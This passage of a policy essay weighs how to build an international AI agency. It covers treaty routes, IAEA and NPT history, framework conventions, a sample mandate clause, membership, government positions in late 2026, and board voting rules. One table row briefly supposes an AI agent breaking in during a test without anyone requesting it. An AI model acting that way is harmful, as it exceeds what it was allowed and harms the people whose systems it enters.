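A list of hazardous applications has no legal force until states accept it in a treaty. If the base agency has a founding treaty, its members can amend that treaty or attach a protocol, a further treaty that binds only the states that accept it. A non-profit has no treaty to amend, and neither do the UN's Panel and Dialogue. The General Assembly could pass another resolution to give those two bodies more work, but this would not oblige any state to license a company or admit an inspector. Drafters starting from any of these bodies would have to write a separate treaty that gives the agency a task, or create a new agency.

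### Four routes compared

| Route | Whom it binds | What it needs | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the founding treaty | Under the IAEA's rules, every member | A two-thirds vote, then ratification by two-thirds of members | More than 26 years so far for the IAEA's latest attempt |
| Add a protocol | States that accept it | The number of ratifications the protocol sets | From four months to 22 years after the parent treaty took effect |
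| Conclude a separate treaty that gives the agency a task | States that join that treaty | The ratifications it sets, and an agency with authority to accept the task | 20 months from signature for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Create a new body with full powers | States that join it | The ratifications it sets, sometimes including named states | Nine months from approval for the IAEA, just over four years from signature for the OPCW |

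The times in the last two rows leave out the negotiations, which took more than a decade for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Only amending the agency's founding treaty can impose new duties on a state that voted against them. Under the IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, an amendment applies to all members once enough of them have ratified it, though a member that objects can leave (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

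In practice, this power is almost unusable. The IAEA's General Conference approved a change to the composition of the Board of Governors on 1 October 1999. By June 2025, 68 members had accepted it out of a required 120, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). In 2019, 62 had accepted it out of a required 114 (IAEA, 2019). The shortfall was 52 both times because the requirement rises by two for every three states that join the agency. The IAEA has completed three amendments, most recently in 1989, but those also concerned the Board's composition and gave the agency no new powers over its members.

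Amending a treaty is slow even when the change binds only the states that ratify it. States agreed in 2005 to strengthen the convention on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, but the change took effect only in May 2016, after Nicaragua became the 102nd state to accept it (World Nuclear News, *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force*, 2016). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that nobody has ever formally amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. States have instead adapted the Non-Proliferation Treaty through review conferences and supplemented the Outer Space Treaty with new treaties.

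A protocol lets willing states begin without the others, which can stay in the base agency and keep receiving its advice. But an extortionist can operate from a state that has not joined. Negotiations can also fail completely. States spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

A separate treaty has much the same advantages, and its drafters need not belong to the agency or wait for its members to agree. A new body avoids compromises with an older institution, but it has to hire staff, write procedures and earn governments' trust while already responsible for restrictions. The best option depends a good deal on what the base agency's founders wrote at the start, as the IAEA's history shows.

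### How the IAEA acquired its powers

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would collect nuclear material from the major powers and put it to peaceful use. The resulting IAEA Statute took effect on 29 July 1957. It gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" they needed, and to anyone who worked with the relevant materials. These rights were strong, but they applied only to projects the agency assisted and to activities for which states requested safeguards (the declarations, measurements and inspections the IAEA uses to verify nuclear commitments). A state that built a reactor without the agency's help could refuse inspection. The agency's first safeguards guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

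The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed thirteen years later. France had tested a nuclear weapon in 1960 and China in 1964, and the United States and the Soviet Union both feared that many more countries would test one too. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970. Each party without nuclear weapons had to conclude an agreement with the IAEA that put all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this as a division of labour in which the treaty contains the states' commitments and the agency checks them.

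This did not require an amendment to the Statute, because Article III already allowed the agency to apply safeguards to any arrangement between states if the parties asked. Without that clause, the NPT's drafters would have needed either an amendment or a new inspectorate. The founders of an AI agency could include a similar clause even if they wanted the agency only to give advice. The clause would impose no duty on anyone, so it should be fairly easy to negotiate, and it would save later drafters years of work.

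The NPT covered far more nuclear material than the original arrangements, but it did not carry over the Statute's broad rights of access. The model agreement that states adopted in the early 1970s limited routine inspections to agreed points at declared facilities. Iraq, which had joined the NPT, took advantage of this by letting inspectors visit its declared sites, including the research centre at Tuwaitha, while running a secret weapons programme partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors discovered the programme after the Gulf War of 1991.

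The IAEA's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, six years after that discovery and 27 years after the NPT took effect. A state that adopts the protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more sites, so they can look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Additional Protocol*, 2021). After the Board's approval, each state still had to conclude its own protocol with the agency to be bound by it.

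The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that some states took far longer than others to bring their protocols into force. Australia signed in September 1997, and its protocol was in force by December. Armenia signed six days after Australia, but its protocol did not enter into force until June 2004. The Board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004, Algeria signed it in 2018, and it was still not in force at the end of 2024. By then, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement and four had neither, although the NPT had been in effect for more than half a century.

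So 27 years of effort brought the stronger inspections to about three-quarters of these states. That is an achievement, but the states that decline are not a random sample. Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, notes that Brazil, which has its own enrichment plant, opposes making the protocol a standard requirement. States can also stop applying the protocol, as Iran did in February 2021 after applying it under its 2015 nuclear deal, according to a chronology from KVIA, an American television station.

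Correcting even a known weakness can take decades when each state has to agree. States with very little nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol" that suspends most inspections. In 2005, the IAEA's Board decided that the original version was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter text. The IAEA reported that 15 states still had the old version at the end of 2024.

The NPT and the Additional Protocol each followed events that frightened governments with very different interests, and it is unclear whether AI will follow the same pattern. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, includes the criticism that states share no view of AI's risks comparable to their reaction to Hiroshima. An AI disaster might create one, but the Model Additional Protocol came six years after the discovery in Iraq, which suggests that drafters should have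 a text ready beforehand.

### Framework conventions

A framework convention is a treaty that states general aims and leaves most detailed obligations to later protocols. It typically imposes broad duties and creates a conference of its parties that meets regularly to negotiate the rest. The UN's 1992 climate convention is the best-known example. Using one for an AI agency would make later protocols part of the plan from the beginning.

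*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a convention to share AI's benefits, reduce global risks and make legitimate decisions about AI's future. To get quick agreement, the convention would at first create little more than a conference of the parties. The first protocol would deal with public safety, and a core group of states could adopt it before other states did. The protocol would create an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, a political council, a scientific commission, a joint laboratory and a body to settle disputes. National regulators would issue licences under common standards, and the agency would license and audit directly in countries without a suitable regulator.

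The protocol sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk to global public safety. Systems with negligible risk would need no international rules, and those with manageable risk would need a licence. Only the joint laboratory could develop and run systems in the third tier, and nobody could develop those in the highest tier until adequate safeguards existed. Drafters of an extension could apply the licensing and prohibition tiers to applications with few changes. The laboratory tier fits less well, because some applications, such as controlling a power grid, cannot be moved to an international laboratory.

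In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas are more worried about how long protocols take to come into effect. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The two protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity took 10 and 21 years. But the Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect only four months after its parent convention. The ozone hole had alarmed governments, and only a few companies made the chemicals. An AI protocol might move that quickly for an application with few suppliers and an obvious danger, but probably not for one that thousands of companies offer.

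Vague duties can do harm in the meantime, because governments may treat the minimum as all they need to do. Villalobos and Maas also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that choosing a framework convention is itself a sign of political stalemate, so the protocols will be difficult too.

They recommend a hybrid convention that would contain detailed obligations wherever states already agree, create or designate a body to verify them immediately, and list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. One precedent is the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which set detailed rules for transporting waste and left liability to a protocol.

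The hybrid is better than a purely general convention, but it works only where agreement already exists. Villalobos and Maas think many governments and experts would accept red lines on certain types or uses of AI. The three lists of prohibitions compared earlier had no entry in common, which suggests that the first detailed obligations would be few. A ban on using AI to design biological weapons is the best candidate, because nearly all states have already renounced those weapons and the ban would only make that promise more specific.

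The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, would be a poor foundation for an extension. Villalobos and Maas point out that it makes exceptions for national security, defence and private companies, and that a state outside the original group can join only if every party consents.

### Restrictions that wait for a trigger

States that disagree about whether an application is dangerous today may still agree on what to do if it becomes dangerous. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty based on this principle. Developers that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would need audits of their models, security and management. Government AI safety institutes would examine the results. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the treaty's parties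 would have to ensure that development paused.

A state that expects AI to remain safe gives up little by signing, and in an emergency states would not have to start negotiations from scratch. But the agreement depends on a reliable trigger. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their lowest computing thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Tests of what a model can do are more informative but still unreliable. In 2024, the UK's institute said that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, adds that a model that can answer questions about biology cannot necessarily help a novice make a weapon.

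Who judges the risk also matters. An institute may hesitate to halt its own country's leading company, and a foreign institute that finds against that company may be accused of sabotaging a competitor. An international agency could at least specify the tests in advance and have a foreign institute repeat them.

An extension could use triggers for individual applications, such as a tested threshold for services that find software flaws. Triggers would suit uses whose danger is still uncertain, but would make little sense for automated control of a power grid, where a mistake can black out a neighbouring country at any level of capability. Models might also pass the test before the treaty takes effect, and states that signed because they expected no restrictions might then refuse to ratify.

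### A treaty that creates its agency at once

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building it. The version on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by two MIRI leaders, would establish an International Superintelligence Agency immediately. The treaty's commentary says this is because the NPT could use an agency that was already more than a decade old, while no such agency exists for AI.

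The new agency would start with a conference of all parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat. The secretariat would have divisions for tracking chips, verifying their use and controlling research. Its director-general could change some technical limits at once if waiting would create a security risk, which is much faster than the process for the Novichok amendment. The changes would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved them.

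Scher and colleagues at MIRI make the United States and China the initial members of the council in the conference version of their agreement. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist, and they describe a staged version that would build up to the full agreement.

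MIRI's draft covers training and research and would leave people free to use existing AI systems. An extension could borrow its legal structure but would have to change what the agency controls. The director-general's emergency power would also need narrower limits. A lower training threshold affects a few companies about to start a very large run, while a new entry on a list of applications could close thousands of ordinary businesses overnight. It would be safer to let the director-general adjust the threshold of an existing entry and leave new entries to the members.

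If everything is created at once, states can't join for the advice and decide about inspections later. If the major powers refuse to ratify, there will be neither advice nor inspections. That risk is reasonable for MIRI, which thinks partial measures would fail anyway, but much less attractive to drafters who want to control a handful of applications and would accept gradual progress.

### Promoting AI and restraining it

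Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would both set and monitor safeguards for the most advanced models and promote research and access. Belfield expects the agency to grow in stages. National AI safety institutes would test models and agree on methods, and international summits would turn those methods into standards. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised, and inspections of data centres would come last.

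A separate Secure Chips Agreement would press countries to comply with the agency's safeguards. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not comply. Belfield calls the agreement an NPT for AI, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) similarly restricts nuclear exports to countries without safeguards. He thinks the agency would probably begin with the United States and its allies but not China.

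Other proposals also combine the two purposes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's proposal for the United States and China to negotiate a "Grand Bargain" and set up an initial agency by 2028. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an essay from the National University of Singapore, calls for an agency that would spread AI's benefits and support safety standards but would not license every model.

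The main argument for a dual mandate is that promotion gives states a reason to join. The IAEA's membership seems to support this. Most of its roughly 180 members have no nuclear power stations but can get help with uses such as cancer treatment and crop breeding. However, India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the IAEA and have never joined the NPT. The benefits may have attracted them to the agency but did not persuade them to accept the most important restriction.

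The OPCW has even more members, 193, although promoting chemistry is a minor part of its work. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states another incentive to join, because its parties may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside it. Together, the two cases suggest that states accept restrictions more readily when they would lose something by refusing. That supports Belfield's chip agreement more than it supports the dual mandate.

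Access to chips might also persuade governments to accept an extension, even though many hazardous applications need only a few chips. A government that wants advanced chips for its universities has a reason to pass a law against AI-assisted extortion, whatever hardware the extortionists use. The incentive weakens if the government can buy or smuggle chips from elsewhere. Belfield admits that export restrictions encourage smuggling and the growth of domestic chip industries, and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the restrictions.

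Critics of dual mandates fear an agency that promotes an industry will regulate it too gently. The clearest nuclear example is a national body, the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed civilian nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up after years of complaints that it put the industry first. Twenty years later, states adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires each party to separate its nuclear regulator from bodies that promote nuclear energy. Many IAEA members have therefore accepted this rule for their own governments, although the IAEA itself does not follow it.

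The evidence against the IAEA is weaker. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme largely because they had no routine access to undeclared buildings, and the agency's role in promoting nuclear technology does not explain that lack of access. The inspectors also work in a different department from the staff who help countries use the technology. Still, the dual mandate affects the agency's budget, since developing countries have often insisted that spending on assistance keep up with spending on inspections.

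A bigger danger is that promotion spreads the means of doing harm. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, under a deal between the two governments. An AI agency could make the same mistake more easily. If it gave poorer countries' laboratories access to a model that designs viruses, it would distribute one of the applications it was supposed to control. The agency should promote only applications that are not on its list, and treat any request for a listed one as a licence application. With that rule and a separate inspection department, a dual mandate seems worth the risk.

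### A sample mandate clause

Article II of the IAEA's Statute is a useful model for an AI agency, but it has weaknesses. It directs the IAEA to "accelerate and enlarge" atomic energy's contribution to peace, health and prosperity. The duty to prevent military use covers only assistance that the agency provides, supervises or controls, or that others provide at its request. An AI agency with the same wording could restrict only the systems it had supplied. Belfield's version avoids this by covering all frontier AI, but it keeps "accelerate and enlarge", which would encourage members to judge the agency by how fast AI spreads.

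The clause below could go into a separate treaty or a protocol. It assumes the civilian scope, the schedules and the exclusion of speech recommended earlier.

> The Agency shall widen access to peaceful uses of artificial intelligence. It shall also control, directly or through national regulators, the supply and use of applications that this treaty prohibits or lists in its Schedules. If these duties conflict, control prevails. Parties shall hold operators responsible for what their systems do, including actions no one requested. The Agency may verify other commitments on artificial intelligence at the request of the states that made them. It may not list an application because of the opinions or factual claims its output expresses. This mandate excludes military activities unless the Chemical or Biological Weapons Convention prohibits them.

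| Phrase | What it permits | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "widen access to peaceful uses" | Training, computing time and tested systems for countries that lack them | Help with weapons, and a duty to increase the use of AI for its own sake |
| "directly or through national regulators" | Licensing by the agency, or certification of states that license | A claim by a state that its own regulator is beyond the agency's review |
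| "supply and use of applications" | Rules for the company that offers a service and for its customers | Limits on training a model |
| "prohibits or its Schedules list" | Bans by purpose in the treaty and detailed rules in the schedules | Action against anything the members have not agreed to control |
| "whether or not anyone requested it" | Responsibility for a break-in by an AI agent during a test | The defence that nobody intended the harm |
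| "if the states that made them ask" | New verification tasks without an amendment | Inspections under other agreements on the agency's own initiative |
| "opinions or factual claims" | Restrictions on instructions for making a pathogen | Control of political speech or misinformation |
| "excludes military activities unless" | Action against a defence laboratory that designs biological weapons | Autonomous weapons and nuclear command systems |
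| "control prevails" | Refusal to supply a listed application to a member | An argument that the duty to promote AI entitles a state to it |

Governments would probably argue most about "supply and use". A company that trains a model able to design viruses and keeps it on its own servers has neither supplied nor used the application, so the agency could not order the company to protect the model from theft. Drafters could add a duty to secure any model that passes a test named in the schedules. This would close a serious gap but also bring the agency into the laboratories of the leading AI companies. The governments of those companies may have supported control of applications to avoid that.

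## Membership and voting

The sample mandate would bind only the states that accepted the treaty, so the agency could do little to control supply if the suppliers' governments stayed out. Drafters have to decide which states must join before the agency starts work and how members will vote on new restrictions. Many governments will refuse to join until they have seen the voting rules.

### Which states the agency needs

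A limit on training models could start with very few members. The United States and China host most of the leading developers, and Britain, France and Canada have several more. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan matter too, because their companies make advanced chips or the machines and materials for producing them.

Control of uses appears to need every country in the world, but in practice it depends on the application.

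| Listed application | States the agency needs from the start | Cost if the other states stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Services that find software flaws | Hosts of the companies with the most capable services | Extortionists keep safe places to work, and can run open-weight models there |
| Automated control of connected power grids | Every state on the same grid | Almost none |
| Design of biological agents | Hosts of capable models, and of companies that make DNA to order | A laboratory can move to a non-member |
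| Nuclear launch decisions | The nine nuclear-armed states | None |

Control of models and control of uses can therefore begin with much the same members. The agency needs the United States and China for everything in the table except power grids, where a rule among European neighbours could work without either. Later members matter more to an agreement on uses, because each one leaves extortionists one fewer country in which to take refuge. A hundredth member would add almost nothing to a training agreement unless somebody built a large data centre there.

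Open-weight models make wide membership more valuable. When a company runs a model on its own servers, its home government can order it to refuse a customer. Once the company has published the parameters, only the government of the user's country can do much to control how the model is used. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so an agency without China would lose its best chance to ask for safeguards before release. It would then depend on a hundred other governments to control their use.

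The agency could still have some effect without one of the two powers. Its members could apply the rules to any foreign company that sells to their citizens, as the EU does under the AI Act, and few developers would give up such a market. But the same company could keep selling an unlicensed service to an extortionist in a non-member state, who could use it to attack a hospital in a member state.

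### Universal, closed or opening later

Universal membership would let every state join from the beginning, as the IAEA and the OPCW do. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, argued for it in Shanghai in July 2026, saying "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a Völkerrechtsblog post by the legal scholar Jianyun Huang, argues that equal votes would keep the technologically advanced states from dominating the rules. Huang also admits that the IAEA's members, whose interests and levels of development differ, have often deadlocked.

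A closed club would admit only the states that host leading developers. A dozen governments can negotiate faster than 190, and these have the experts and can give orders to the companies. But they would be writing rules for other countries' hospitals and power grids, and would be tempted to regulate their own industries too lightly. A club would work reasonably well for limiting training but poorly for controlling uses, because it would have no members in most of the places where the misuse will happen.

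Starting with a few states and admitting others later is meant to combine the speed of a small club with the reach of broad membership. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, grew this way. Seven states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in 1975 in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. China joined in 2004, and the group now has 48 members. But it admits new members by consensus, which has allowed China to block India's application since 2016.

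The founders of an AI club could avoid that problem by writing the entry conditions into the treaty. A state might qualify once it had a regulator able to license the listed applications and had agreed to report serious incidents. Admission would then be automatic, or at most need a majority vote. Latecomers would still have to accept schedules they did not help write, so the treaty should set a date for all members to review them, perhaps five years after it takes effect.

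The best arrangement is probably a base agency open to every state, with an extension that starts with fewer members and admits others under set rules. The base agency can be useful without any particular state, but the extension depends on certain states joining. Its drafters can require certain ratifications before it takes effect, although the wording is risky. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by all 44 states it names, and three decades later it is still not in force. The IAEA's Statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so no single government could block the agency's creation. A similar formula for AI could produce an agency without either the United States or China, so drafters might require one of them to ratify and leave a seat open for the other.

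### Government positions in December 2026

By early December 2026, no government had formally proposed an agency with the powers that an extension would grant. The closest was a call led by Finland and Norway for UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, support verification and bring governments together once AI reached certain levels of capability. The list of signatories that the President of Finland published on 21 September 2026 has leaders or ministers of 20 states, plus the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

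The call covers both standards, which would fall within the base agency's work, and verification, which would need an extension. The signatories did not ask for a power to prohibit or license anything. It is still encouraging that they include Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates as well as much of northern Europe.

President Trump, by contrast, told the United Nations on 22 September that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). He said the country was far ahead of China and would stay ahead, and that he would not stifle the industry's growth. The next day, Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the Security Council for international cooperation on safety standards. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest American developers of advanced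 models outside Google, were thus more open to international rules than their government.

The US rejection may not be permanent. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a treaty that took three or four years to negotiate would go to his successor. The successor would need two-thirds of the senators present to approve it, a requirement that has stopped several treaties American diplomats helped write, including the test-ban treaty.

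China prefers an organisation of its own. Its legislature ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first state to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members, up from the 29 that signed in July (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam were among those that signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). The spokesman said that China was still setting up the organisation, which would focus on practical cooperation and on building skills and capacity in developing countries.

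The organisation's founding agreement provides for only a Council, which takes the decisions, and a Secretariat, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. The Council may also grant observer status (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, 2026). Magliveras thinks the organisation could produce binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty, and that the UN would then find it hard to exclude the organisation from UN discussions.

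Drafters might build the extension in Shanghai, through the World AI Cooperation Organization, instead of in Geneva or New York. Huang would like something close to this, with the organisation setting binding standards for high-risk civilian applications and monitoring whether members comply. The organisation already has a treaty and includes China, one of the two indispensable states. But the United States is not a member, and the only European members are Serbia, Belarus and Russia. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, Veronika Blablová calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now, though she warns Europe against dismissing it. Membership need not divide states permanently, since Kazakhstan, a founding member, also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call.

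The United States and China have been more willing to talk to each other than to join a common institution. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that AI should remain under human control. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, added that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

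These talks could help an agency even if they never mention one. The two governments might agree on a short text about a single application, such as help with biological weapons, and later ask the agency to check compliance. The sample mandate allows the agency to verify other commitments at the request of the states that made them. The agreement would have to be in writing for inspectors to have something to check.

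France instead brought companies into the agreement. On 9 November, nine states and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris that is often called the Paris Call. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists the states as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Early reports gave different numbers. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries and ten companies. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

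The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, a public collection of test results, and better sharing of incident reports. Developers also promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The text is very cautious about institutions. The signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The French Center for AI Safety, which helped to organise the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, complained that the declaration is too weak, and it does not set a shared limit on risk. An agency would mainly use the declaration as a source of comparable tests, which the schedules will need if they set thresholds by capability.

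Britain signed in Paris, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham also wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage the risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting.

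The proposal is interesting more for the G20's membership than for its text, which is still very general. The United States, China, India and Russia all belong, so the Compact would reach the governments that stayed away from both the September call and the Paris declaration. But the G20 works by consensus, so any of them can weaken the Compact, and G20 communiqués are not binding. Drafters can realistically hope for a sentence that accepts independent checks in principle, which they could take to the UN review later in 2027.

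### Could the United States lead a body that includes China?

In May 2026, OpenAI supported a US-led global body for AI governance that would include China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a report by Bloomberg. Governments would use the body to develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk deployments. The first two tasks belong to a base agency, but the third does not, and it could grow into a common list of controlled applications.

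The idea correctly identifies the two states that matter most, but Beijing would probably not accept US leadership. Two months after OpenAI's proposal, China founded an organisation headquartered in Shanghai, with a membership that Washington does not influence. China would also have reason to suspect that a US-led body would set the benchmarks to suit American companies. Since September, it has also been hard to see Washington leading such a body.

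The early IAEA shows that both superpowers can accept an institution that one of them proposed. Eisenhower proposed the agency, but the Soviet Union helped negotiate its Statute, and its headquarters were placed in neutral Vienna. Its first director general was an American, but all his successors have come from states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency could follow this example by putting its headquarters in a third country, choosing its director general from a state without a leading developer, and giving the United States and China seats of equal standing. These changes would remove the least acceptable feature of OpenAI's proposal while keeping its main merit.

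### Do major powers restrict themselves?

The historical record is a more general reason to doubt that the leading states would accept restrictions. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute, meaning another way to achieve the same military end. For example, the nuclear powers gave up little by renouncing biological weapons in the 1970s, because they already had a more reliable way to deter an attack. Even so, the Soviet Union then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme.

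Emery-Xu and colleagues consider non-proliferation combined with norms about use, which they call NPT+, the only multilateral arrangement with a strong precedent. Under NPT+, the powers that have the technology keep it and help stop others from acquiring it. They think this may be a necessary foundation for governing AI, although it may work less well than it did for nuclear weapons. They also discuss verified restrictions and an international monopoly. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring but could erode national sovereignty. They conclude that it is too soon to tell which of the three is most feasible.

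This finding may apply less to an agency that controls a few civilian uses, because it concerns the development of military technology, and the sample mandate leaves out both training and most military activity. Civil aviation may be a better guide. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created the International Civil Aviation Organization, covers only civil aircraft and expressly exempts those used by the armed forces, customs and police. Governments agreed on standards for airliners while continuing to build bombers, often using the same manufacturers.

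The comparison is a little too optimistic, because no government loses an advantage over its rivals when airliners become safer. Trump's stated reason for rejecting regulation is to keep an advantage, so it makes sense to consider the listed applications separately.

- A ban on designing biological weapons with AI takes nothing from the major powers that they have not already promised to give up. The finding has little force here, though the Soviet programme is a reason to want verification.
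- Grid control has hardly any military value for the state that operates the grid. The finding does not apply.
- A nuclear launch decision is entirely military, but a ready substitute exists, namely the people who make that decision now.
- Services that find software flaws are the difficult case. Intelligence agencies want the same ability, may buy it from the same companies, and have no obvious substitute that is as fast or as cheap.

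A military exemption for flaw-finding services would remove the direct conflict but leave indirect ones. A company's civilian sales help pay for the model that its government also uses. Rival governments would learn roughly how capable the model is from a public test score. Inspectors checking the company's customer records might find that a defence ministry is a customer. Drafters should expect the major powers to resist this entry more than all the others together, and should not make the whole treaty depend on it.

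### Filling a 35-seat board

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 seats. The outgoing Board designates the ten member states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member state from any region not represented among the ten. These states, usually 13 in total, serve for one year. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, 11 each year, with regional quotas. The leading nuclear states therefore always have seats, but designated members hold little more than a third of the total.

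An AI agency could use the same division, although "most advanced" would be harder to judge. Only a few countries can train leading models, and the tenth-ranked country might be far behind the second. Ranking countries by computing power would also reward governments for building more data centres. A workable measure might be the number of services from each country that pass the treaty's capability tests, since the agency would license those services.

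Suppose all 35 members of such a board vote on whether to add an application to the list. Under a two-thirds rule, the proposal needs 24 votes, so 12 votes against will defeat it. Under a simple majority, it needs 18.

| Rule | Votes needed to list | Votes that block | Can the 22 elected members list it alone? | Can the 13 designated members block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 18 | 18 | Yes | No |
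| Two-thirds | 24 | 12 | No, they need two designated members | Yes |
| Two-thirds, including a majority of designated members | 24, including seven designated | 12, or seven designated | No, they need seven designated members | Yes |

A simple majority would let states without any leading developers list a service over the objection of every government that hosts such a developer. The agency would rely on those host governments to license the companies, and a government that has just lost a vote on its most profitable industry may refuse to license them or leave the agency. A simple majority might still seem fair, since the states without leading developers include most of the possible victims.

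A two-thirds rule reduces that danger but makes it easier to block the listing of a hazardous application. A company that wants to keep its service off the list would need to persuade only 12 governments, and a country with many allies could find that number among them. If the application is dangerous, it remains uncontrolled for each month of delay. The drafters' choice of rule therefore depends on whether they consider it worse to list something harmless or to fail to list something dangerous. Failing to list is the worse mistake when the harm is irreversible.

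Combining the two voting rules would handle both emergencies and unjustified restrictions better than either rule alone. Members could list an application for six months with 18 votes, and the listing would lapse unless 24 members voted to continue it. The host governments would have time to examine the evidence. A minority of 12 could end a restriction that turned out to be unjustified, but could not prevent one in an emergency.

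The treaty must also specify whether the required fraction is of all members or only of votes cast. The IAEA's Board usually decides by a majority of members present and voting, so abstentions do not count. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Nineteen is more than two-thirds of the 22 votes cast, but five short of the 24 needed for two-thirds of the Board's 35 members. The OPCW's Executive Council requires two-thirds of all its members for matters of substance, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Many governments will prefer to abstain when the United States and China disagree, so an AI agency that counted all members might find it nearly impossible to list anything. Counting only votes cast, with a minimum of perhaps 18 in favour, would be safer.

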